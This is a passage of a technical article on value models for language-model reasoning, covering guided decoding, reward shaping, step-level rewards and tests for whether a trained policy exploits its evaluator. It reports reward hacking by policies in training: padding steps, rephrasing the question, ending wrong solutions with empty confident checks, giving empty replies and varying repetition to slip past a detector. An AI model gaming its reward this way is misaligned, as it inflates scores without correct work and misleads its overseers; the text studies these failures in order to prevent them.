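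Even a false statement in the reasoning may barely change the true value. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where a model already had the correct answer and inserted a claim that the model had made an error and that a wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The 95% interval for the drop from 94.4% to 93.6% is −1.7 to 3.6 points.

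An accurate value model for this policy should therefore have lowered its predictions by only about 0.01 on average. A large drop would be reasonable for a PRM that judges whether each step is correct, but wrong for a model that predicts the final outcome.

### What the tests reveal about four faulty evaluators

The table compares four evaluators on tasks where half of all solutions succeed. The constant evaluator predicts 0.5 at every unfinished prefix. The noisy evaluator adds an independent random error to each true value, and the biased one adds 0.1 to each. The last evaluator gives exact values for an older policy. In the earlier example, where the policy comes to choose A 80% of the time, this evaluator's residual at the question is 0.68 − 0.5 = +0.18.

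| Evaluator | Bellman residual | Sampled completions | Calibration by depth | Neutral insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero until the last step, then positive or negative depending on the prefix | Correct on average, but can't tell good prefixes from bad ones | Correct at the start, but can fail later if easy problems finish early | No change |
| Noisy | Nonzero at individual prefixes, zero on average | Errors in both directions that average zero | High predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low | Random changes |
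| Biased | Zero until the last step, then −0.1 | 0.1 too high at every prefix | 0.1 too high at every depth | No change |
| Trained on another policy's solutions | Nonzero where the policies' different choices change the average next value | Wrong where the policies' chances of success differ | Errors are usually largest early, when more choices remain | No change if the insertion is neutral for the older policy |

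## Using the value model to guide decoding

A value model can improve a language model's answers without changing the language model. In the simplest method, the language model writes several complete solutions and the value model picks one. The value model can also score partial solutions during generation, after each step, block of text, or token. Scoring more often can make it possible to abandon a bad solution earlier, but the decision then depends on smaller score differences between less complete solutions.

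### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N samples N solutions to a question and returns the one the value model scores highest, so only the ranking of finished solutions to the same question matters. A value model could give every unfinished solution the wrong score, or score all solutions to a question 0.3 too high, and still give the best solution the highest score. TDRM's small gains in best-of-N tests are therefore weak evidence about its scores for unfinished solutions.

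Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose three solutions with answer A score 0.3 each, and one with answer B scores 0.8. Best-of-N returns B, while the weighted vote returns A, by 0.9 to 0.8. Squaring every score would keep the ranking but change the totals to 0.27 and 0.64, so the vote would return B.

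Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, tried both rules on eight solutions per question, using a value model with about 1 billion parameters.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote without a value model | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 85.9 | 54.0 |
| Weighted majority vote | 88.5 | 59.2 |

Best-of-8 was no better than ordinary voting on GSM8K and worse on MATH-500. The value model helped most when combined with voting. Unlike voting, best-of-8 can also be used for proofs and other tasks that have no short answers to count.

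### Comparing unfinished solutions

Beam search keeps several partial solutions, samples a few continuations of each, and keeps the continuations that the value model scores highest. The value model therefore has to rank unfinished solutions. If two continuations start from the same prefix and have similar lengths, many of the model's errors affect both scores equally and don't change their ranking.

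Errors that change with depth don't cancel when the candidates differ in depth. This happens if the search ends each step at a line break, because steps vary in length, or if it can return to any prefix written so far. Suppose it must choose between two partial solutions:

| | Short branch, 2,000 tokens | Long branch, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Prediction | 0.45 | 0.50 |

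The search keeps the long branch and discards the better one, so the chance of success falls from 60% to 50%. An unjustified rise in estimated value of about 0.00004 per token between these depths is enough to cause this mistake.

If both predictions were 0.15 too low, the search would choose correctly. But the same offset could cause a mistake once one branch finishes, because a finished solution with a correct score of 0.60 would beat an unfinished one whose true value is 0.70 but whose prediction is 0.55. Search therefore needs predictions that agree across depths, including the last one, which is the best reason to expect consistency training to help.

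### Value-Guided Search

The largest of these experiments on long reasoning is in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trains its value model only on outcomes. The data set has 2.5 million reasoning traces, with over 30 billion tokens, from about 45,000 mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote a total of 14 solutions to each problem. The researchers cut each solution at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed it from each point, giving 56 completions per problem.

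The larger models supply varied prefixes, but all the completions come from one model, so the labels estimate that model's values. Each prefix gets a single completion, compared with eight per step in Math-Shepherd. The method also doesn't need to divide the reasoning into steps, which is difficult when a solution contains hundreds of line breaks.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues wanted more cut points near the beginning, where outcomes are harder to predict. But their printed formula makes the probability of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, which puts about 65% of the cuts in the second half.

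They also dropped problems on which all 56 completions failed. This removes questions with faulty answers, but it can make the remaining hard problems look easier. For example, if each problem in a group has a true success rate of 1%, all 56 completions will fail on about 57% of them, and the remaining problems will show an average success rate of about 2.3%.

Every token in a completion gets the completion's final label, which is correct, incorrect or incomplete. A completion is incomplete if it reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens. The value model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learns to predict this label by minimizing a cross-entropy loss, and the probability it assigns to "correct" is the value. The loss includes only the completion's tokens and gives each completion equal weight regardless of length. Training used no bootstrapping and took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs.

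For a budget of N generations, the search keeps N/2 partial solutions and samples two alternative next blocks of 4,096 tokens for each. It keeps the best half of the new candidates and repeats until the solutions are complete, then takes a weighted majority vote. Larger budgets are split across several independent searches, which keeps the solutions more varied. Since a solution has at most four blocks, the value model scores it no more than four times.

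The main test used the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with N = 256 on four high-school competitions of 30 problems each. A single solution was correct 19.4% of the time, and an ordinary majority vote reached 39.7%. The table shows average accuracy with four scoring models.

| Scoring model | Weighted vote on independent solutions | Block search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
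| Pairwise reward model, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Of the six-point gain over an ordinary vote, 3.5 points came from weighting the votes and 2.5 from guiding the search. The reported standard deviations are 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the gain from search is less certain. A separate test supports it, though, because choosing the intermediate blocks at random, with the same final vote, gave lower accuracy across the budgets tested. Search did not help in the same way when best-of-N replaced the final vote.

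Some of the gain may come from finishing more solutions. Up to half of the unguided solutions hit the token limit, and guidance shortened the average solution from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens. A value model that learns which blocks lead to unfinished answers can improve accuracy even if it is poor at detecting mathematical mistakes. In one example, the value model scored a rejected block with a serious algebra error at 0.337 and the selected block at 0.999. The score of 0.337 is reasonable only if the policy would recover from the error about a third of the time.

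Wang, Zhou and colleagues compare the 45.7% with 41.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but o3-mini had one attempt per problem. The budget is 64 generations in the abstract but 256 in the results table.

The same value model improved the average score of larger policies, but it helped less with 14 billion parameters than with 7 billion. With 7 billion, search averaged 56.4% and an ordinary vote 50.5%. With 14 billion, search averaged 61.0% and the vote 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6%, below the vote's 67.0%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the value model's training data.

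Their estimate of the added compute is much too low. They put the value model's compute at 0.024% of generation for the smallest policy, but they count only one token per scored block, and a transformer has to process all 4,096 tokens to score it. Even if it reads each token only once, a value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the number of arithmetic operations. For the smallest policy, search therefore saves arithmetic over an ordinary vote only if it needs less than half as many generations. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, the increase in arithmetic is about 11%. The added time is smaller, because a model can read a block's tokens in parallel but must write them one after another.

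*KARL* (2026) applies the method to agents that look up information. A 4-billion-parameter value model trained on outcomes chooses between two candidates each time the agent writes a query, a summary or an answer. The agent repeats the whole search several times and combines the results.

### Reweighting every token

A value model can also adjust the policy's probabilities before each token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use this rule, written here with the penalty weight β from the soft Bellman condition:

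π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V̂(s′)/β)

Guided decoding multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor that grows with the predicted value after that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the value model makes the same error for every possible next token, the error cancels in the rescaling. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) studies the values of candidate tokens relative to one another because absolute values also depend on the difficulty of the question and on the prefix.

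Small errors in these differences have large effects. In a 4,000-token solution, one token typically changes the true value by about 0.008. At β = 0.1, a true difference of that size between two tokens changes their relative odds by 8%, while an error of 0.05 changes them by 65%. Such errors can affect thousands of choices in one solution, and the method has to score several possible tokens at each position. Block search makes far fewer choices, and a block can change the chance of success more than a single token can.

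Mudgal and colleagues put the reference model's ordinary values into the rule. Q♯ instead uses soft values, which give the best policy under the KL penalty. Zhou, Wang and colleagues first learn p, the reference model's chance of success after each token, from final outcomes and without bootstrapping. They then multiply the token's probability by

p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p

At β = 0.1, this factor is almost proportional to p unless p is tiny. In the A/B tree, Q♯ therefore chooses A 80% of the time, while the rule with ordinary values chooses it 99.8% of the time. Q♯ can leave more probability on B because later guidance can still steer generation from B towards its correct solutions.

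The two rules also respond differently to errors. If the model overestimates a token's value by 0.05, the rule with ordinary values multiplies the token's weight by 1.65, whatever the true value is. Under Q♯, the same error multiplies the weight by about 1.06 if the true value is 0.8, but by 6 if it is 0.01. Accuracy at low values is therefore especially important for Q♯.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared Q♯ with a controlled-decoding (CD) baseline that uses ordinary values. The last two columns show how far each guided policy moved from the reference model.

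| Test and policy | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ beat CD by 0.6 to 2.2 points in accuracy and cut the KL divergence by at least half. The accuracy gain can't be attributed to soft values alone, because CD was also trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Switching Q♯ from cross-entropy to squared error lowered its validation accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, which is about as much as its lead over CD. Guiding the much larger Llama 3.1 70B with a 1-billion-parameter value model raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 63.1%.

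### Bootstrapped and outcome-trained guides

Neither Value-Guided Search nor Q♯ tests whether bootstrapping produces a better guide. Controlled Decoding comes closer to testing this, but on chat and summarization rather than reasoning. Mudgal and colleagues trained two value models from the same small PaLM 2 model. CD-FUDGE, based on the earlier FUDGE method, learns to predict each response's final reward. CD-Q learns from a Bellman-style target, the average of its own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

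In the first experiment, the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, which can be measured exactly. When the CD-Q and CD-FUDGE value models reweighted single tokens, both gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the methods that retrained the policy. When they chose among whole blocks, CD-Q matched best-of-N with far fewer samples, 6 instead of 50 at a similar reward and KL divergence. CD-FUDGE did clearly worse.

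Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise explains the gap, because CD-FUDGE's predictions for finished responses were much less accurate. Both methods train on the actual reward at the end of a response, so the extra error there must come from training the same network on earlier prefixes or from a difference in the data. Length may also suit bootstrapping unusually well, because many different texts have the same length so far and the network can treat them alike. A mathematical solution's chance of success depends on much more of its content.

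On helpfulness and harmlessness, the advantage nearly disappeared. Choosing among blocks worked well with both value models, though neither matched best-of-N. Mudgal and colleagues also checked how often each model picked the response that people preferred in 1,500 test pairs. CD-Q did so 63.1% of the time and CD-FUDGE 62.9%, a difference of three pairs. The reward model used to train them reached 70.9%.

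The training data may also have differed. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-FUDGE on the reference model's own responses because its outcome targets require them, while CD-Q can learn from text from any source. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that using the reference model's own responses has a practical benefit, because each response supplies a training target at every position.

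*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a loss that trains a model to predict each step's value with one that trains it to pick the better of two steps, and uses the trained models to guide a tree search in mathematics. The pairwise loss did slightly better, with 16% against 15% accuracy for linear models and 13% against 10% for small neural networks. With both losses, the models learn from outcomes that the search has already averaged, so the comparison doesn't test bootstrapping. The case for guiding reasoning with bootstrapped value models therefore rests mainly on the argument about depth and on TDRM's mixed results.

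### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest score also favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose eight candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score is 0.64 on average, which overstates the chosen candidate's true value by 0.14. With 64 candidates, the average overstatement is 0.23.

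This does not harm the choice, since all eight candidates are equally good, but it causes errors if the developer treats the winning score as an estimate of success. If the developer scores the winner again with independent noise, the average score falls back to 0.5. A test of Bellman consistency that includes only winning prefixes would therefore find an average TD error of −0.14, even if the model's predictions were correct on average before selection. Using the winning score as a training target for the previous prefix trains the value model to overestimate, and repeating this over several blocks can increase the error.

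Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, trace this bias to work on Q-learning by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and apply it to beam search. They consider one correct candidate among n, whose true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. With noise of standard deviation σ, they predict that search helps only up to about

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Beyond this number of candidates, the best wrong one is expected to outscore the correct one. When Δ and σ are both 0.1, the limit is 2.6.

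But search can help even when this condition isn't met. With eight candidates and the same Δ and σ, the correct candidate scores highest about 39% of the time, while a random pick is correct 12.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, choosing the highest-scoring candidate always beats choosing at random. If search does worse than a single sample, the scores probably favor wrong candidates systematically, or are much noisier for some candidates than for others.

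Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping up to four partial solutions out of 16 candidates. When they scored candidates by the policy's own confidence in its text, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed for Qwen. When they used the Math-Shepherd PRM instead, accuracy rose by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. Random noise alone would not produce the drops for Llama and Mistral, so the confidence of these two policies is apparently a misleading guide to correct reasoning.

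### When guidance changes the policy

Guidance also changes which continuations follow a prefix, and therefore the prefix's true value. Suppose the decoder samples two first steps in the A/B tree and keeps the better one. It begins with A 75% of the time, so its chance of success from the question is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, even if later steps are unguided. A prediction of 0.5 is still correct for the unguided policy, but it has a Bellman residual of +0.15 under the guided one.

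Guidance can also change which branch is better. Suppose a solution that begins with B succeeds only if the next step is right, which happens 20% of the time, and the value model can recognize the right step. A search that samples eight next steps will find it 83% of the time. If the value model can't detect the mistakes that follow A, solutions through A still succeed 80% of the time. B is now slightly better for the guided policy, even though A has the higher unguided value (0.8, compared with 0.2 for B).

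Zhou, Wang and colleagues give a similar example to explain why they use soft values. One branch always earns a reward of 0.1. In the other, the reference model earns a reward of 1 on 5% of attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.05. Ordinary values favor the first branch, although a guided policy could earn the full reward in the second. At β = 0.1, the second branch has a soft value of 0.70, so Q♯ favors it.

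A guided policy also writes prefixes that the reference model rarely would, and the value model may score these inaccurately. Q♯ collects data for such prefixes by having the guided policy write up to a random point and the reference model finish the solution. The training target in every round is therefore still the reference model's chance of success, which Q♯'s formula requires. A second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

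*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the guided policy write whole responses, then retrains the value model on their final rewards. The new value model predicts how well that guided policy will do, but guiding with it changes the policy, so its values are again slightly out of date. Liu and colleagues ran two rounds with four responses per prompt. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the guided responses to unguided ones 77.5% of the time, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of guidance.

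*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) reports a more direct test on GSM8K. Retraining the value and outcome models on a mixture of old and new search data raised accuracy from 51.9% to 53.2% with the original policy and from 54.1% to 56.5% with an updated one. Continuing to train the old models on new data alone gave 52.0% with the original policy and 55.2% with the updated one, so the old data was still useful.

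PPO already trains a value model, or critic, alongside the policy, but developers usually discard it afterward. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) proposes keeping the critic and using it to guide a tree search. The critic was trained on outputs from recent versions of the policy it will guide, but its values still estimate how well that policy does without the search.

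## Turning step values into rewards for the policy

Guided decoding leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a developer can instead turn the value model's scores into rewards and train the policy to increase those rewards. Even accurate values can produce harmful rewards if the developer converts them in the wrong way.

### Paying for the value or for the change in value

Suppose each step's reward is its value. A solution whose values rise from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.0 at a correct answer earns 2.4 in total, while ten steps that each have a value of 0.6 earn 6.0. The policy therefore earns more by adding steps that make no progress than by finishing the solution, even if all these values are correct.

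In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) similarly found that policies ended up only rephrasing the question when trained with a much stronger model's success probability as the step reward. The stronger model could solve the problem from almost any prefix, including one that merely restated the question.

The alternative is to reward each step with the change in value. A step that leaves the value unchanged at 0.6 gets zero reward. Over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in a sum of TD errors, so the total reward is the last value minus the first, however many steps there are.

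### The shaping theorem and its price

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it has a history of backfiring. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, because it received no penalty for riding away from the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. They start from a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and add this reward for moving from s to s′:

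F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's discount factor. Adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, even if Φ is poorly chosen. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. Without discounting, Φ must also be the same at every final state, and developers normally set it to zero there.

This last condition is the important one for text. Each prefix has only one history, so any step rewards are changes in a potential equal to the running total of rewards so far. If every step earns 0.6, the scheme fails because that potential ends at 1.8 for a three-step solution and 6.0 for a ten-step one.

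When a value model is used as the potential, the policy receives a reward of V̂(s′) − V̂(s) for each step before the last and R − V̂(s) for the last, where R is the verifier's reward. These rewards sum to R − V̂(question). Since V̂(question) is the same for all solutions to a question, their ranking by total reward depends only on the verifier, however inconsistent the value model is.

Because exact shaping preserves the optimal policy, it can make learning faster or steadier but can't give the policy a better goal. From any prefix onward, the shaped rewards add up to R − V̂(s), which is also the advantage that PPO computes at λ = 1. A value model used as a potential therefore serves the same purpose as a critic. Shaping has no effect with GRPO, which uses one total reward per solution, because subtracting the group's average removes V̂(question). Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value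 Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that store action values, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to their initial values.

### What breaks the cancellation

Clipping negative rewards to zero can bring back the cyclist's problem, because the policy can get more reward by repeatedly making a mistake and correcting it. If the values go from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, the changes are +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4. The total reward is 0.4 without clipping and 0.8 with it.

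Normalizing rewards within a group can make a solution's total reward depend on its number of steps. Suppose the average step in a group earns 0.05. Subtracting this average from every step's reward lowers the total by 0.50 for a ten-step solution but by only 0.05 for a one-step solution. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried a baseline of this kind in *Stop Summation*, the policy learned to write its whole answer as a single very long step. They fixed this by subtracting a baseline once from each token's total future reward. Dividing all rewards by the same number does not cause this problem.

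If each step's reward is the change in value, V̂(s′) − V̂(s), discounting can reward the policy for delaying failure. Suppose a wrong solution's value rises from 0 to 0.8 at the first step and falls back to 0 when the verifier rejects the answer 100 steps later. Without discounting, the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.99, the final −0.8 counts as only −0.29 at the first step, which leaves a net reward of 0.51. Using γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) as the reward restores the cancellation. A λ below 1 in the policy's advantage estimate can also keep the final correction from reaching early tokens, unless a critic already predicts it.

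Responses that reach the token limit also need an explicit rule. If the step rewards stop there, the total reward is +0.3 for a solution whose potential rose from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it never gave an answer. Treating the cut-off as a failed ending, with a reward of 0 and a potential of 0, makes the total −0.5.

The verifier can also be wrong about such responses. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, it began to accept long, repetitive responses, some of which had reached the token limit. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to the repetitive responses they could detect, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

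### Crediting a solution by its worst step

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, keeps the PRM's step scores but replaces their sum with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps receive zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. The weighted scores then replace the original ones as rewards, and the rest of the training code stays the same.

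Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incorrect nine-step solution. The first three steps only plan the work, and the first error comes in step 5. The last row below applies their formula with T = 0.1, the setting they used in training.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
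| Credit from summing | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit from PURE | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Summing the step rewards makes the planning steps more likely and every later step less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. PURE instead makes all the steps up to the worst one less likely.

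The experiments used about 8,000 MATH problems and a PRM trained on human step labels. With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and its benchmark average fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved checkpoint. In the last column, the verifier checked answers on only a tenth of the problems.

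| Starting model | Before | Verifier alone | PURE, PRM alone | PURE, PRM and some verifier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which that model scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. Without this benchmark, the three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 45.3, 45.4 and 46.0. On the other two starting models, the combination still leads the verifier alone by about three points.

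These runs are good evidence against summing PRM scores, but they don't show that taking the minimum is better than rewarding changes in value, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test. The minimum also suits only some kinds of score. In the A/B tree, a solution that starts with step B has a value of 0.2 after that step, so its minimum is at most 0.2 even if the answer is correct. A PRM that judges whether each step is correct would give step B a high score if it is sound, so PURE suits that kind of PRM.

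PURE has no guarantee like the shaping theorem's, because it changes what the policy maximizes. The policy can't raise the minimum step reward by padding its response, but it also can't lower it by leaving steps out. When trained with rewards from the PRM alone, the policies eventually gave empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score can't reflect whether the response ends there.

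### Measuring progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues do pay for changes in value, but they measure them under a separate policy μ, which they call the prover. Each step's effective reward is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the trained policy's own chance of success after the step, which comes from the outcome reward. The second is the change in the prover's chance of success, multiplied by a weight α. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this change.

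A separate prover is necessary because an ordinary policy update already estimates the policy's own advantages. Adding them again multiplies the update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

The prover must also have intermediate strength. Setlur and colleagues consider provers that make K attempts from a prefix and succeed if any attempt does, so a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a weak policy succeeds 2% of the time after one step and 1% after another. The gap between the two success rates grows from 0.01 to 0.04 with K = 4, and to 0.20 with K = 32. In the A/B tree, where the policy succeeds 80% or 20% of the time, K = 32 shrinks the gap from 0.6 to less than 0.001 because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step.

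Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change in the prover's value. Exact shaping would also credit the step with all later changes, which cancel its own. Without that cancellation, the prover's values affect the direction of the update. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time after step X and 40% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 30% and 50% of the time. With α = 3, X scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and Y scores 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, before subtracting the prover's current value from both. The update favors Y, which helps only if the policy later learns to continue from Y as well as the prover does. Their theorem therefore requires a prover whose values distinguish the policy's steps without ranking them too differently from the policy's own values.

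This scheme helps exploration because a good step earns credit even when the solution later fails, whereas outcome rewards penalize every step of a failed solution equally. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using α = 5 and α = 3 respectively. Both models were more than 7 points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training steps. The best prover for both was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, which the policies soon outperformed.

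The saving in steps doesn't include the compute needed to build the PAV. Its training data contained over 300,000 prefixes with about 20 completions each, or roughly 6 million completions. The whole reinforcement-learning run for the 2-billion-parameter model used 10,000 batches of 32, or 320,000 responses. A PAV therefore saves compute overall only if the developer can reuse it across many runs. Responses were also limited to 512 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use in their solutions.

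Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tried a similar mixture on ALFWorld's household tasks, giving equal weight to the policy's action value and a reference policy's advantage. Without the reference policy, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With it, success rose steadily to 82%, above the reference policy's 65%. But the reference policy's values came from 70,000 trajectories and the other targets from 10,000, so the steadier learning may be partly due to the additional data.

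### What the verifier must settle

Rewarding changes in value stops the policy from gaining reward just by adding steps, but the total still depends on the last value. If the value model supplies that value, the total is V̂(last) − V̂(question), and the policy can increase it by raising V̂(last). Suppose the question scores 0.4. A wrong solution that ends with a confident but empty check of its answer might score 0.95 and receive a total reward of 0.55, while a plainly written correct solution scores 0.90 and receives 0.50.

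If the verifier supplies the last value, the wrong solution receives a total reward of −0.4 and the correct one +0.6, because any undeserved rise in value at an earlier step is later cancelled. Bellman consistency can't replace the verifier, because a value model can be consistent on the policy's usual solutions and still overrate an unusual ending. TDRM's reward is still partly exposed to this error, since a fifth of its weight goes to the PRM's score near the end of the solution.

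Checking only some of the problems protects less against exploitation of the PRM than PURE's results suggest. A verifier reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems adds at most 0.1 to the average reward per solution, and the policy might gain more than that by exploiting the PRM on all of them. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated PURE's setup with another PRM trained on human labels, some runs failed even with these verifier rewards.

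The choice of reward therefore depends first on how many training problems the verifier can check. If it can check all of them, the developer should give the verifier's reward at the end of each response, count cut-off responses as failures, and use the value model only as a critic or an exact potential. If the policy almost never succeeds, it learns little from outcomes alone, and the change in a prover's value at each step is worth adding to the reward. It would make sense to reduce the weight of this term as the success rate rises, so that the final policy is trained only on the verifier's reward, although Setlur and colleagues kept the weight fixed.

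If the verifier can check only some problems, the developer can use the lowest step score from a PRM that judges correctness as the reward. The developer should track verified accuracy on held-out problems throughout training and stop when it falls, even if the PRM's score is still rising. Without a verifier, it is safer to use the value model to choose among finished solutions than to train the policy on its scores.

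## Testing whether the policy exploits the value model

A policy exploits its evaluator when training raises the evaluator's score without making more answers correct. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines a single update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the expected training reward while lowering the expected intended reward. In reasoning tasks, the verifier provides the intended reward, so a developer who can check answers to held-out problems can measure both rewards.

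The change in accuracy after one update is usually too small to distinguish from noise. On 500 problems with an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so developers compare the score and accuracy over many updates. The definition excludes runs in which the score rises while accuracy stays flat, although the evaluator has failed in those runs too.

If the evaluator's final score is a probability of success, the average score minus the accuracy measures overestimation better than comparing the directions of the two curves. If this gap grows from 0.05 to 0.40 during training, the evaluator ends up overestimating the policy's success rate by 40 percentage points, whether accuracy rose or fell. The scores of a PRM that judges step correctness or outputs raw logits are not on the same scale as accuracy, so only the directions of the two curves can be compared.

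### Which errors a policy can exploit

Some of an evaluator's errors are random, so it scores one text too high and a similar text too low. These errors inflate the winning score in best-of-N, but they do less damage in reinforcement learning because they don't favor any particular way of writing. Their effects on the policy mostly cancel, unless the training set is so small that the policy can memorize individual overrated texts.

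A shared error is more dangerous. If the evaluator overrates every solution that ends with a confident check, the policy can add such a check to all its solutions, and the evaluator will then overrate them all.

The value model can also fail on prefixes unlike its training data. If it was trained only on serious attempts at a problem, its training doesn't determine how it scores an empty reply. The starting policy almost never writes empty replies, so a wrong score for them has little effect until training makes them more common.

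These errors need different remedies. More data of the same kind averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a blind spot if the feature involved rarely leads to failure in that data. Fresh solutions from the changed policy, with verified outcomes, can correct both blind spots and errors on unfamiliar prefixes.

### The case that consistency protects

Suppose the true value is 0.4 at three successive prefixes, but the evaluator outputs 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The one-step target for the middle prefix is the next prefix's score, 0.4, so TD training removes the spike. Outcome targets also average 0.4, but each is either 0 or 1, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 of them. Bootstrapping can therefore remove an isolated error with much less data. This helps most when a single high score mid-solution affects the output, for example when a decoder keeps a block of text because of it.

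Retraining the value model on the policy's own solutions also protects against exploitation. Suppose the policy has learned to end wrong solutions with a check that verifies nothing, and the value model scores the result 0.95. The verifier returns 0, so the last TD error is −0.95. Training lowers the score of the last prefix, which lowers the target for the prefix before it, and so on back to the step where the solution went wrong.

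This favors bootstrapping only when some solutions lack a verified outcome, because Monte Carlo targets lower all these scores at once when every solution has one. If the verifier can check a tenth of the problems, the evaluator can learn from that tenth that empty checks lead to wrong answers. Bootstrapping can then pass the lower scores of late steps back to earlier steps in the other nine-tenths, which Monte Carlo training can't use.

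### The case that it does not

Suppose the policy can open with a persuasive but wrong move, after which it always fails. Any other opening succeeds half the time, and the evaluator correctly gives it 0.5. The evaluator gives 0.95 to every prefix that contains the wrong move, so every TD error after that move is zero until someone checks the answer. Without that check, nothing in the training data contradicts the 0.95.

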